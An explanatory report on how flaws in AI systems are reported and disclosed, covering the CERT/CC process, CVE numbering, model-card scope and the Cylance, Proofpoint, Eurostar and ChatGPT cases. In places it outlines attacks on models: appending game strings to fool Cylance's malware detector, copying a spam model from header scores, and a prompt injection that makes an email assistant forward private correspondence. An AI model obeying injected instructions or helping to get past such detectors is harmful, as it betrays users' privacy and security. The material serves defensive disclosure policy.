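# Disclosing flaws in AI systems: procedures, deadlines and legal protection

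## How software flaws are reported and disclosed

In flaw disclosure, someone outside a company tells it about a defect in one of its products, and the public later learns of the defect. For about thirty years, software security has had conventions for who is told first, how long the maker has to fix the defect, and when the finder may publish. AI systems have no settled equivalent, and proposals for one generally start from the software conventions.

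In January 2025 a German security researcher, Benjamin Flesch, found that one part of OpenAI's ChatGPT service set no limit on the number of web links in a request. Anyone could submit thousands at once, and OpenAI's servers would try to open them all, which could swamp a targeted website with traffic. According to CyberScoop's *‘Severe’ bug in ChatGPT’s API could be used to DDoS websites*, Flesch tried to reach OpenAI's security team through Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug-reporting programs for others. He also tried OpenAI's bug-reporting address, its data privacy officer, its support teams and its security researchers' personal GitHub pages. Because the traffic came from Microsoft's servers, he also contacted Microsoft by email, by web form and through Cloudflare, a company that handles Microsoft's incoming traffic. By his account, everyone ignored or dismissed him until news outlets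 reported the story. OpenAI then switched off the faulty part.

That is one man's account, but Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) heard much the same from the researchers they consulted for *FLARE-AI*, a paper presenting a shared reporting form for AI flaws. Many did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, or could not tell which channel applied to what they had found.

### From discovery to public notice

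The software industry handles problems like Flesch's through coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the reporter tells the maker privately, the maker gets time to fix the flaw, and the public hears afterwards. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can exploit to harm a system's confidentiality (by reading private data), integrity (by altering data without permission) or availability (by taking the system offline). Flesch's bug threatened the availability of other people's websites rather than of ChatGPT.

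The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has long handled such cases, and its *An Overview of the Coordination Process* describes how a case proceeds when nothing goes wrong. Someone discovers a vulnerability, either by looking for it or by chance as a user, then works out who makes the product and reports to the maker directly. The maker quickly acknowledges the report and checks whether it is correct. The early reply matters because a reporter who hears nothing cannot tell whether the maker is working on the problem or never opened the email.

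If the maker confirms the flaw, it tells the reporter how and when it plans to fix it, and the reporter agrees to publish on the day the fix is released. The reporter may test the fix before then, which helps the maker because the reporter already knows how to trigger the flaw and may notice if the fix blocks only one way of doing so. Shortly before the release date, each side drafts a security advisory, a public notice describing the flaw and the fix, and shows it to the other for comment. The maker may also share the fix privately with businesses that build on its product, so that they can prepare before the flaw is made public.

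On the agreed day, both sides publish. An entry in the public catalog of vulnerabilities follows, usually soon after. Because publication alone does not protect anyone, CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, which adapts an international standard on vulnerability handling, adds a last phase, deployment, in which the people who run the software install the fix. Until they do, anyone can look up the flaw in the software they are running.

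CERT/CC calls this process very idealized and says nearly all of it can be adjusted, as long as each side keeps the other informed. If a maker stops responding, some reporters publish their findings. CERT/CC accepts this but advises them to send the maker a draft first.

### The reporter, the maker and the coordinator

CERT/CC distinguishes the finder of a vulnerability from the reporter who passes it on. They are often the same person, so "reporter" refers to both here.

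People who report flaws mostly want them fixed and want credit for finding them. An academic also needs a publication, a consultancy wants something to show clients, and a freelancer may want the reward. None of them wants to be sued. The software's maker, which CERT/CC calls the "vendor", wants a report precise enough for its engineers to reproduce the flaw, enough time to fix it without breaking anything else, and no surprises in the press. It may also want to keep the matter quiet, while its users want to know what they are exposed to.

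Most cases need only those two parties. A coordinator can help when the reporter cannot reach the maker, when either is new to the process, or when they disagree about whether a vulnerability exists or how bad it is. In a disagreement, CERT/CC may test the product independently. The hardest cases involve several makers. If ten companies' products share a weakness, the reporter may not know about all ten, and the first company to publish a fix exposes the customers of the other nine. A coordinator can contact all the companies and get them to agree on a date for publishing. It has no product of its own to defend and aims to limit harm to the public.

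### Disclosure policies and bug bounties

A vulnerability disclosure policy is a software maker's public statement of how to report flaws in its products. It covers where to send a report, which products are included, what kinds of testing are permitted, and what happens after a report arrives. Many makers also promise not to take legal action against people who follow the policy, which is known as a safe harbor.

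Writing the policy is a small part of the work. The OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* tells volunteer maintainers to set up a team to handle reports, a channel to receive them, a private place to develop patches, and an embargo list of the parties who may learn of a flaw before the public does and must keep it confidential.

Some governments require such arrangements, and *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) lists the main cases. US civilian agencies and many federal IT contractors must have disclosure policies, and the Food and Drug Administration includes coordinated disclosure in its guidance on medical device security. In the European Union, the NIS 2 Directive requires operators of critical infrastructure to set up a disclosure process, and the Cyber Resilience Act extends this duty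 to software manufacturers.

A published disclosure policy does not guarantee that reports reach anyone. In June 2025 the security firm Pen Test Partners found that it could get around the guardrails of the rail operator Eurostar's customer chatbot and insert its own code into the chatbot's replies. The firm reported this through Eurostar's public disclosure program, but nobody answered, according to Hackread's *Eurostar Accused Researchers of Blackmail for Reporting AI Chatbot Flaws*. After weeks of following up, the researchers reached Eurostar's head of security through LinkedIn. They later learned that Eurostar had outsourced its reporting process at about the time they wrote and had no record of their warning. SiliconANGLE (2025) adds that a Eurostar security executive suggested that further attempts to draw attention to the problem could look like blackmail. Eurostar eventually patched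 the flaws.

A bug bounty goes further than a policy by paying for valid reports, usually more for more serious flaws. Makers often run bounties through platforms such as Bugcrowd and HackerOne, which receive and sort the submissions. Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, describes a researcher, Inti De Ceukelaire, who earned more than $50,000 in bounties from a few weekends of testing AI customer-service chatbots. Payment also gives the maker leverage, because the maker decides which findings qualify and can attach conditions, including limits on what the reporter may publish and when. A reporter who finds a serious flaw outside the list of qualifying problems may have no claim to a reward.

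### The CVE catalog and severity scores

Once a vulnerability is public, the software's maker, its customers, scanning-tool vendors and government agencies need to be sure they are discussing the same one. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability an identifier made up of a year and a serial number, such as CVE-2026-109618. MITRE, a US nonprofit corporation, has run the list since 1999. Rijo (2026), in *CVE*, reports that the list has grown from 321 entries in its first year to more than 300,000 now.

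MITRE delegates some of the numbering to CVE Numbering Authorities, organizations that may assign identifiers within a defined area, usually their own products. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency that sponsors the program, counted more than 460 in 2025, and new ones keep joining. Le Monde Informatique's *Scality devient autorité de numérotation CVE sous l’égide de l’ENISA* (2026) reports that the software company Scality became an authority in November 2026, under the EU's cybersecurity agency. Some authorities cover a whole family of projects. The OpenJS Foundation, for example, now issues identifiers for Node.js, a widely used tool for running JavaScript, and for several smaller projects it hosts.

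Delegation lets the system keep pace, but it also means that a company that numbers vulnerabilities in its own software makes the initial decision about whether a report describes a vulnerability at all. Cattell and colleagues explain that MITRE acts as a "root" above the numbering authorities and handles disputes, so a reporter who disagrees with, say, the Apache Software Foundation over one of its projects can appeal to MITRE.

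The CVE Program is also tightening its rules. Its *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) record a discussion of entries that bundle several distinct vulnerabilities under one number, which makes each vulnerability harder to track and score. The board asked for the recommendation of one vulnerability per number to become a requirement. It also wants escalating sanctions for authorities that break the rules, up to removal from the program.

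After an identifier appears, the US government's National Vulnerability Database publishes its own entry. In the full form that Cattell and colleagues describe, the entry names the affected products in a standard format, classifies the type of weakness, and gives a severity score under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The score runs from 0 to 10 and is higher for attacks that are easier to carry out or do more damage. Flesch's bug scored 8.6. An attacker could use it over the internet with little skill, without a privileged account, and without tricking anyone into clicking on anything.

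A severity score doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw, or whether a particular organization runs the affected product where attackers can reach it. This information matters more as the number of reported flaws grows. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* that the year's new CVE entries had passed 100,000 by mid-November, and argues that security teams need data on exploitation, exposure and business impact to decide what to patch first. CISA has also responded to the rising volume with a framework for improving the catalog's data, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*.

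### Why there is a deadline

In coordinated disclosure, a fixed publication date gives the maker a reason to repair a reported flaw promptly. Without a date, the reporter could wait until the maker had finished, however long that took, and the maker could delay with little harm to itself. A repair immediately takes engineers away from other work. If an attacker finds the flaw in the meantime, most of the loss falls on users, who do not know the flaw exists and so cannot press for a fix or switch to another product. With a known date, a maker that has not acted by then can expect customers to learn that it had warning and did nothing.

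A deadline that is too short also causes harm. If the details come out before the patch, attackers get a description of the weakness while users have nothing to install and can at best use a workaround or turn the product off. A rushed patch may also fail or break something else. The best date therefore depends on how long a competent repair takes, how likely attackers are to find the weakness unaided, and how much publication would help them. In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Telang and Xu model a planner who acts for society and sets a protected period before disclosure, and a software maker who responds to it. They argue that the length of this period affects both the speed and the quality of the patch, so a body such as CERT/CC can use it to reduce the total harm. A common deadline for software is 90 days.

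A 2010 study by Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang concluded that public disclosure speeds up patches, but the effect is hard to isolate. *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?*, a 2016 post on the blog The Shape of Code, used the study's records from the National Vulnerability Database for 2001 to 2003. In the unadjusted data, publicly disclosed vulnerabilities stayed unpatched for longer than privately disclosed ones, the opposite of what would be expected if publicity pushed makers to act faster. A plausible reason, which the post suggests, is that reporters tend to take the most dangerous vulnerabilities to the maker in private, and makers fix the most dangerous ones first.

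To separate the two effects, the post uses a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how various factors raise or lower the chance that a patch appears on a given day, if none has appeared yet. The factors include severity, year, the size of the maker, whether the software is open source, and whether disclosure was private. Rough averaging gives a multiplier of e^0.3, or about 1.35, for private disclosure. The post interprets this to mean that privately disclosed vulnerabilities wait 35% longer for a patch, with a much larger gap for minor ones than for severe ones.

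The post's reading of the multiplier appears to be backwards. In this kind of model, a multiplier above one means a higher daily chance of a patch, so the patch comes sooner. The multiplier for severity is also above one among publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. On the post's reading, makers would therefore be slowest to patch the worst problems, which contradicts the post's own explanation of the raw data. The model also fits poorly, with an R-squared of 0.148 (0.231 in a revised version), and the records are more than twenty years old. The re-analysis therefore doesn't support the idea that publicity speeds up repair, and is at most weak evidence against it. The case for deadlines rests more on the argument about incentives than on this dataset.

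### Flaws, vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents

Software disclosure developed around vulnerabilities. Writers on AI need broader terms because many problems with AI systems involve no attacker. The definitions below closely follow Longpre and colleagues, except that "vulnerability" keeps its narrower security meaning. The example of a vulnerability comes from the OECD's *Lenovo AI Chatbot Vulnerability Exposes Users to Cyberattacks* (2025), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards. The example of a flaw is adapted from Cattell and colleagues.

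| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw | Conditions or behavior of an AI system that violate a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects | A developer presents a model as unbiased and an auditor agrees, but the model turns out to treat a group nobody tested unfairly |
| Vulnerability | A weakness that an attacker can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability | Crafted messages to Lenovo's customer-service chatbot let an attacker steal the cookies that keep users logged in |
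| Hazard | Conditions that may lead to an incident | A chatbot gives the wrong dose for a common medicine, and nobody has acted on it yet |
| Incident | A real event in which a system caused harm, loss or a policy violation | A patient takes that dose and falls ill |

"Flaw" is the broadest of these terms, and one problem can fall under several of them. Longpre and colleagues define "hazard" and "vulnerability" in the same words and distinguish them by who uses them, with safety engineers using the first term and security professionals the second. In practice, the useful test is whether it takes someone with bad intent to bring the problem out. The wrong dose does not, because an ordinary question can produce it.

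Some AI flaws also differ from software vulnerabilities in that there may be nothing definite to patch. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reserves the term "security vulnerability" for problems that meet certain conditions, including having a specific and feasible technical fix. It classes most of the problems Transluce assesses in model behavior and safeguards as "behavioral flaws", which include patterns of behavior that make a system less reliable or harm its users' wellbeing.

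## Why the software process does not fit AI systems

Coordinated disclosure works for software because most of its steps have a visible result. A maker can repeat what the reporter did and watch the product fail, then change the faulty code and release a numbered version that no longer fails. A machine-learning system gets its behavior from patterns in training data rather than from instructions a programmer wrote, so it is harder to tell whether a flaw has been reproduced or fixed.

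### When one wrong answer proves nothing

The first problem arises when the developer checks the report. For most software, one failure that an engineer can reproduce is enough to confirm a flaw. Developers of machine-learning systems expect some errors, so an engineer can confirm that a system gave a wrong answer and still not know whether the system has a flaw.

Cattell and colleagues illustrate this with a spam filter. If someone reports that the filter let one unwanted email through, the developer can add the email to the training data but has learned little. Even thousands of missed emails may not justify changing how the filter works. A report is valuable when it describes an easy way to get spam past the filter, because other people can use the same method.

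A developer may announce an error rate in advance. In another of the paper's examples, the maker of a malware detector states that it misses one malicious file in ten. A reporter who submits a single missed file only confirms what the maker has already disclosed.

Some outputs are unacceptable even once, while other errors matter only in aggregate, sometimes over billions of data points. Cattell and colleagues see no general rule for placing a given error between these extremes. One of their harder cases is content moderation at Facebook, where models and human reviewers apply an intricate rulebook to posts by billions of people. An outsider could collect a damning set of mistakes without showing that the system as a whole is at fault. Facebook could also dismiss a valid complaint by saying the system is working within its normal limits, and the outsider could not verify this.

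### The Cylance malware detector

People who check a software flaw report also assume that an attack either works or doesn't. In a SQL injection, for example, an attacker types a database command into a web form, and the site either returns protected records or doesn't. Cattell and colleagues point out that machine-learning models often lack such distinct exploited and unexploited states.

An early case involved an antivirus product from Cylance that used a neural network to classify programs as malicious or harmless. In July 2019 the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber announced a way to fool it. SecurityWeek reported that the product seemed to give special treatment to files associated with a certain video game. Skylight added strings of text from the game to malicious files, and the product then classified them as harmless. An attacker needed little skill and did not have to rewrite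 the malware.

CERT/CC's public note on the case, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), says the attack reportedly succeeded on about 85% of the malicious files tested, compared with 50% in Cylance's internal tests. CERT/CC considered the attack easy at either rate. But no particular percentage separates a detector that makes mistakes from one that an attacker has broken, and CERT/CC left every component of the severity score blank.

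Official descriptions of the effect also differed. In the emailed version of *Cylance Antivirus Vulnerability* (2019), CISA warned that a remote attacker could take control of an affected system. On its website, CISA said only that a remote attacker could bypass the product's detection, which matches CERT/CC's account. Bypassing detection may help an attacker take over a computer, but the malicious file still has to reach the computer and run, and other defenses may stop it.

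The success of many attacks on models depends on surrounding conditions. An adversarial example is an input, often an image, altered slightly to make a model misread it. Cattell and colleagues note that simple steps such as compressing the image can defeat some of these attacks. CSET's *Securing AI*, a report on how vulnerability disclosure should adapt, similarly criticizes published attacks on machine-learning systems because they tend not to account for practical obstacles such as poor lighting, noisy data or a second sensor that contradicts the first. CSET wants people who disclose flaws to make more effort to include working exploits. That would help a developer judge the danger, although an exploit that works against one deployment may fail against another that uses the same model.

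### Repairs that leave the weakness in place

Cylance released a patch on July 21, three days after Skylight publicly disclosed the flaw. The company added controls to detect tampering with a file's features, trained the model to detect when a few features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. In its statement for CERT/CC's note, Cylance called the vulnerability "fully remediated".

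CERT/CC disagreed. It expected the patch to block the strings Skylight had used and make similar tricks harder to find. But it judged that the remaining features almost certainly left an attacker enough room to fool the model, because researchers had deceived similar neural networks in other fields, such as facial recognition. It therefore told customers to install the patch and add other layers of detection. It also described the flaw as one of a broad class of machine learning weaknesses that it did not expect to be easy to fix.

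In the software process, the release of a fix is the signal to publish. Here the maker and the coordinator agreed that a patch existed but disagreed about whether the problem was solved. If the publication date depends on a fix, the parties first have to decide whether "fix" means blocking the reporter's example, making the whole class of attack harder, or making it impossible.

Cattell and colleagues list several ways to deal with a flaw in a model. A developer can retrain the model, change its architecture or redefine its purpose. The developer can also add a second component, such as a detector that blocks hate speech before a chatbot's reply reaches the user. The chatbot's model can still produce hate speech, so the problem remains for anyone who uses the model without the detector.

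A developer can redefine a model's purpose without changing its behavior. For example, it might warn that its image model is vulnerable to a known kind of adversarial example and should not be used for sensitive work. This warning gives customers useful information, and the flaw may then count as a declared limitation. But a person who reported the flaw and retests the model will see the same behavior as before.

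Some developers do not fix reported flaws. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) describe how Boucher and colleagues reported that a single invisible character encoding could disrupt a range of commercial language-processing models. The researchers got little response, and most providers did not implement a fix at the time. Providers of ordinary software also ignore reports, so this case does not prove that the lack of fixes was due to the technology.

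### Models that change, and copies that cannot be recalled

Most consumer AI models run on the developer's servers, where the developer can replace them at any time. Users often cannot see which version they are using. Cattell and colleagues note that once a developer has dealt with a problem, nobody outside can reproduce it, and that frequent updates can make behavior vary from day to day. A deliberate repair or an unrelated update may therefore stop a reporter's demonstration from working before anyone at the company has tried it.

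The same uncertainty affects the reporter's test of the fix. Suppose that a prompt produces a harmful answer 5% of the time. Someone who tries it 20 times has about a 36% chance of seeing no harmful answer, even if the developer has changed nothing. Retraining can also bring back a flaw that had disappeared. Cattell and colleagues therefore propose that developers keep the reporter's examples and rerun them periodically.

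Hidden changes are a problem with any online service, and OpenAI could simply switch off the faulty feature that Flesch had found in ChatGPT. AI systems have more possible causes to separate. As Longpre and colleagues explain, Anthropic's Claude comes in several model families, versions and modes, and people reach it through a website, a programming interface or other companies' products. A developer who receives a report that names only "Claude" may not know what to test. A catalog entry also cannot easily list the affected versions if only the developer knows which version was running.

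Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves, so that anyone can download and run it. The developer can release a better version later but can't alter or withdraw the copies people already have.

Many people also fail to patch installed software, but a person running vulnerable software is usually the potential victim and has a reason to update. If a released model gives dangerous help to someone who asks in the right way, a person who wants that help has good reason to keep the old copy. Releasing a fix then does little to reduce the danger. Publishing the flaw may also show people who hold the old weights how to use it, and nobody can remove it from their copies.

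Users still have the usual incentive to adopt a fix when the flaw harms them. For example, a company that has built a model with a hidden weakness into its own product wants the fix, although it may have to test the replacement with the rest of the product before switching.

### Why Proofpoint's flaw got a CVE number and Cylance's did not

CERT/CC's Cylance note lists "CVE IDs: None" and gives no reason. In the same year, a flaw in another machine-learning product did get a CVE ID, which Cattell and colleagues describe as the first for an issue caused by a machine-learning model.

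Proofpoint Email Protection, a spam filter, wrote its scores into email headers, which most readers never see. According to NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), an attacker could collect these scores, use them to build a copy of the scoring model, and study the copy to learn how to write emails that the real model would rate favorably. NVD classifies the weakness as "Incorrect Comparison", a category for faulty comparisons in code, which poorly describes copying a model from its outputs.

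Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) disputes how much this mattered. Proofpoint said the attack assumed that a customer used only one spam engine, when the vast majority also used a newer one that adjusted its scoring in real time for each recipient. According to the company, the attack also assumed that the spam rules were not being updated, when they were updated every five minutes, and that the customer's mail system returned undeliverable messages with the scores still attached. Cattell and colleagues also find the case less straightforward than an ordinary vulnerability, because building a useful copy takes a great many examples.

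Proofpoint accepted that the flaw affected all versions of the product but gave it a severity score of 3.7 out of 10. The company counted a small loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity or availability, so the score covers the leak of information about the model but not the malicious emails that an attacker might deliver with that information. To mitigate the problem, Proofpoint told customers to stop messages to nonexistent addresses from bouncing back and, if they wished, to remove the scores from the email headers. Neither step changes the model, and Proofpoint classified the remedy as a temporary fix in its scoring.

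Some of the contrast may come from how the CVE list works. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2021), in *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems*, explain that CVE numbers go to vulnerabilities in particular products and in protocols, but not to whole categories of vulnerability or to configuration errors. Part of Proofpoint's flaw would be familiar to a security engineer, because the product gave away information in a header. Cylance's flaw was in what the model had learned, and CERT/CC thought that removing the video game strings would leave similar weaknesses.

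This explanation is incomplete. Cylance's flaw was also in a particular product, and one of Proofpoint's two remedies was a configuration change. The difference may also have depended on who asked for a CVE number. In these two cases, having a number was a poor guide to how serious a machine-learning flaw was. The Cylance attack was easy and worked at least half the time, yet a customer who searched only the CVE list would not have found it. The Proofpoint attack, which was on the list, took much more preparation, and the vendor rated its severity as low.

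Jonathan Spring and Allen Householder, who wrote the Cylance note for CERT/CC, also co-wrote *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2020), which considers what would happen if flaws in machine learning regularly received CVE numbers. Among other benefits, they and their co-authors expected better communication between machine-learning researchers and the people who defend working systems.

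The later presentation raises the question of whether a CVE number should apply to a learning algorithm or to a trained model. Numbering the algorithm would be close to numbering a category of weakness, which the CVE list does not do. The developer might replace a numbered model within weeks, and someone would then have to check whether the new one had the same flaw.

### CERT/CC's experience with AI cases

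CERT/CC's parent institute at Carnegie Mellon set up a response team for AI security incidents in 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*. In 2024, CERT/CC staff published a white paper on lessons from coordinating AI disclosures. CERT/CC's web guide to disclosure also discusses AI on its page *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response*.

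Reported flaws in AI systems can be hard to investigate and fix. An analyst may see what goes into a model and what comes out but know little about what happens in between, and the developer may not know either. Many AI products also contain models from other companies. The product's maker may be unable to inspect these models for weaknesses, and may find it hard to update the product if it depends on a specific version of one.

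CERT/CC also finds that many new vendors are surprised to receive reports from outsiders, and compares their reactions to the stages of grief, from denial and anger to acceptance. When it spoke with AI developers and researchers, their expectations about disclosure varied even more than those of connected-device makers, and it was not always clear what "fixing" a vulnerability would mean.

Most of these difficulties also occur outside AI. CERT/CC wrote the original list after studying internet-connected devices in 2014 and 2015, and later realized that much of it also applied to AI. Inexperienced companies and components that nobody can inspect are familiar problems, and some may ease as the industry matures. Disagreement over what counts as a repair is less likely to disappear with experience, because in cases like Cylance's it comes from how the models work.

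CERT/CC recommends continuing the discussion and adapting solutions to different systems, but does not conclude that AI needs an entirely separate process. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms* similarly describes the FLARE-AI reporting form as a counterpart to the platform that CERT/CC already uses for software vulnerabilities.

### Are AI vulnerabilities special?

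Some security specialists would argue that the existing process is good enough. Piao and colleagues describe both this position and its opposite. On this view, a system has a vulnerability if a command makes it leak private data, whether the command exploited a database or a language model. Disclosure policies should therefore focus on which security property was violated and need not cover the mechanism in much detail. *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, a 2021 working paper by Dempsey and Grotto, also favors applying existing cybersecurity policies to AI, partly because this would make organizations more aware of weaknesses in the systems they adopt.

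CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability supports this argument because it does not exclude trained models. In the version that Spring and colleagues quote, a vulnerability is a set of conditions or behaviors that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. The cause can be a defect in the code, a design decision or an unexpected interaction between systems.

Suppose an assistant can read and send a user's email. An attacker sends the user a message with hidden instructions, and the assistant follows them and forwards private correspondence to the attacker. This is a prompt injection, in which text a model was only meant to read directs what it does.

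The software process handles most of this case. The assistant has broken confidentiality, so the report falls within an ordinary security policy. The reporter can supply the message, and the developer can send it to a test account. Even if the attack succeeds in only three attempts out of ten, the leak is serious, because no rate of leaking private correspondence is normal for an email assistant. The reporter also has good reason to keep the details private while the developer works on a fix, since other attackers could copy the message. The CVE list already covers comparable cases. Cattell and colleagues cite a 2023 entry for a language-model exploit that let an attacker run code remotely.

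The mechanism also affects how the developer can repair the flaw. A programmer can prevent a SQL injection by keeping the database command separate from what the visitor types. A language model receives its instructions and the email as a single stream of text, so training it to refuse one hidden instruction may not stop a differently worded one. A control outside the model, such as requiring the user to approve every outgoing message, may be more dependable, and the developer can test it like any other software. For this kind of flaw, the existing process mainly needs a more careful definition of a fix.

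A biased hiring model is much harder for the software process to handle. Suppose a company uses a model to rank job applicants, and a researcher finds that it gives women lower scores than equally qualified men. Nobody has stolen data, altered the model or taken it offline, so confidentiality, integrity and availability are all intact. A policy that covers only those properties gives the company grounds to reject the report.

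The company could accept the report by adding fairness to its list of protected properties, but it would still need to decide how much unfairness counts as a violation. Cattell and colleagues point out that a model may not match a demographic split exactly even if its maker calls it unbiased. If the maker has declared no margin of error, any difference breaks its promise, although the same difference might be within industry standards. The researcher also has to show that the pattern does not come from an unrepresentative sample of applicants.

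The reasons for initial secrecy also differ. With the email assistant, early publication could help attackers. The hiring model can do harm without an attacker, and applicants may lose jobs while the researcher waits for the company to respond. Cattell and colleagues think that the developer of a biased model deserves a chance to correct it, but that users and members of the affected group also need to know about the bias so they can adjust. A private period still gives the company time to check the evidence, but it does not protect applicants the way it protects users of vulnerable software.

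The argument that AI vulnerabilities are not special therefore holds up well for security violations but poorly for many other flaws. Companies' policies show a similar division. Piao and colleagues studied 264 AI vendors and found that policies accepted vulnerabilities defined by security goals most consistently, at 91%, compared with 71% for prompt injection, 45% for harmful output and 17% for hallucination, in which a model makes things up. They also compared the policies with 320 public incidents involving 47 of the vendors. Most of the incidents concerned the safety of the systems' output, while the vendors' policies concentrated on technical vulnerabilities.

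## Deciding which AI flaws can be reported

A developer that invites reports has to say which problems it will consider. In software security, the definition of a vulnerability usually settles this, but that definition doesn't cover a biased hiring model or a chatbot that gives wrong drug doses. Two proposals would let people report such problems. Cattell and colleagues would accept a report when a system behaves differently from what its developer has said about it. Longpre and colleagues designed the FLARE-AI form to take every flaw, hazard, vulnerability and incident, whatever the developer has said.

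### Holding developers to what they declare

Cattell and colleagues define a flaw as unexpected behavior outside a model's defined intent and scope. The intent is what the developer says the system is for and how well it should perform. The scope sets the system's limits, including failures the developer already knows about. Under this definition, behavior that doesn't contradict the developer's declarations is not a flaw, even if most users would object to it.

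Developers would declare both in an extended model card. A model card is a document that describes a model's purpose, performance and limits, and some developers already publish one. The extended version would cover the whole system, including any filters around the model, and would be precise enough for an outsider to test its claims.

In the paper's sample mission statement for an image generator, the developer promises pictures that are "safe for work, safe for children, and free of demographic bias". A sample performance measure is that pictures of people in particular careers will match US demographic rates. A reporter could then request a thousand pictures of doctors, count the women and compare the result with US figures. Without this measure, the reporter and the developer would first have to agree on what "free of demographic bias" means.

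According to the sample statements for a malware detector, it sorts Windows programs into malicious and harmless, and counts adware as malicious. For any customer with more than 100 devices, the stated error rates are one false alarm per thousand harmless files and one miss per ten malicious files. Someone who shows that the detector routinely labels adware harmless has a valid report. A ten-person office can't file a valid report just because it received three malicious files, since the stated rates don't apply to a customer that small.

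The scope section of the card lists known problems that the developer will not or cannot fix within the next year. In one sample, a language model has no protections, so prompt injections are out of scope. In another, a malware detector is weak against packing (compressing or scrambling a program, which can disguise it), and the developer does not plan to change this.

With this approach, the same behavior can be a flaw in one product and not in another, which is often reasonable. Meta published an extensive card for its Llama 2 model, while the French developer Mistral published a sparse one for a base model that other companies could adapt and build into their own systems. A company that buys an unfinished component should expect to add its own safeguards, but members of the public shouldn't have to do that to use a finished chatbot.

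Some companies already make such declarations. In its May 2026 bug bounty policy, Anthropic says that its coding tool Claude Code can change any file in the working folder if the user has turned on automatic acceptance of edits, and that other software may then run those files. Anthropic considers this the user's responsibility and not a vulnerability. A security researcher may disagree, but knows the company's position before working on a report. Under the policy, Anthropic may also pay $100 for a report that leads it to describe a security risk in its documentation, so a report can change the declared limits even if the product stays the same.

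### Developers that promise little

The weakness of this approach is that a developer can limit which flaws are reportable by promising little. If a company describes its chatbot as an experimental text generator that may be wrong about anything and is unsuitable for medical questions, every wrong drug dose falls within the declared limits. The developer writes the card and has a reason to keep it vague, since each precise promise gives outsiders something to test and publicize. Customers may prefer a product with stronger promises, but the people a system harms are often not its customers, like the job applicants in the hiring example, who didn't choose the model that ranked them.

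Cattell and colleagues would require a comprehensive card, although they acknowledge that no standard for such cards exists. They address the problem mainly through a "common use" clause for general-purpose models, which brings a widespread use into scope even if the developer never planned for it. The developer sets a numerical threshold for "common", regularly reviews how people use the model, and adds any use that passes the threshold to the card. People can then report flaws that affect that use.

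If the chatbot company sets its threshold at 1% of users and a quarterly review finds that 3% ask about medicines, medicine questions go on the card. The company can then no longer dismiss a report of a wrong dose by pointing to its original description. If a report concerns a use not yet on the card, an independent panel decides whether the use is common, then considers how severe and widespread the harm is. The panel can recommend handling the problem as a flaw immediately, or decide that the public should know about it even though it is out of scope.

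Much depends on who sets the threshold, which the paper gives only as a placeholder ("X% of users or Y number of deployments"). At first, each company would identify the common uses of its own models. Later, a coalition of vendors or an independent body might take over and keep a public list, the Common Use Enumeration, in which each use would have a number, much like vulnerabilities in the CVE list.

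Under the initial arrangement, the company that wrote the narrow model card also decides when a use is common, and it holds most of the records that could prove it wrong. A coalition could stop one member from setting an unusually high threshold for common use, but all its members would benefit from a high threshold. An independent body would not benefit, but it would need usage data from the developers. Developers of models with downloadable weights lack this data because they cannot see how people use the models on their own computers.

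Whether the threshold is a percentage or a fixed number also matters. On a service with 500 million users, a 1% threshold would exclude a use involving four million people. A fixed number would include it, but might also include almost everything else on a service that size. Neither works for rare but very dangerous uses, such as seeking help with a biological weapon. Because the panel considers severity only after deciding that a use is common, these uses would have to be on the card from the start or be brought into scope by a separate procedure.

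The clause also sets no performance standard. Even once the card covers medicine questions, a reporter still needs to know how many wrong doses per thousand answers are too many. Pointing to common use therefore works well against a developer that defines its product's purpose too narrowly, but less well against one that avoids saying how well the product works.

### Accepting every kind of report

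Longpre and colleagues define flaws to include violations of an implicit policy, so a reporter does not have to show that the system violated a commitment in its model card. A user who asks for a medication dose and gets a wrong answer can report it as a hazard, even if the developer has disclaimed medical use and few people ask such questions.

Accepting reports of every kind of flaw also saves reporters from interpreting each company's rules. At OpenAI, several reporting options could cover the same category of problem. Google divided prompt attacks into four categories and accepted three in its reward program. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 existing reporting systems and found that only three accepted all kinds of hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents. All three were public collections of AI incidents rather than developers' own programs.

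However, recipients have more reports to sort through, so the form asks reporters to classify the problem at the start. The form also does not bind developers, who still apply their own rules when they decide whether to investigate a FLARE-AI report, fix the problem or pay for the report. Broad intake therefore cannot replace a declared scope, but it can complement one. If many people report wrong doses from a chatbot that is supposedly not for medical questions, the reports are evidence that people now commonly ask it such questions.

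### What AI vendors accept

Piao and colleagues examined how companies set scope. They took their 264 vendors from nine AI product categories published by the market research firm Gartner, leaving out companies that only put a chatbot on their website. For each vendor, they searched bug bounty platforms, the web and security.txt files, which websites use to list their security contacts. They found 168 policies, divided them into 15 elements such as scope and rewards, and coded each policy's statements about AI. Two of the researchers independently coded the same 100 passages and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816 (1 is perfect agreement).

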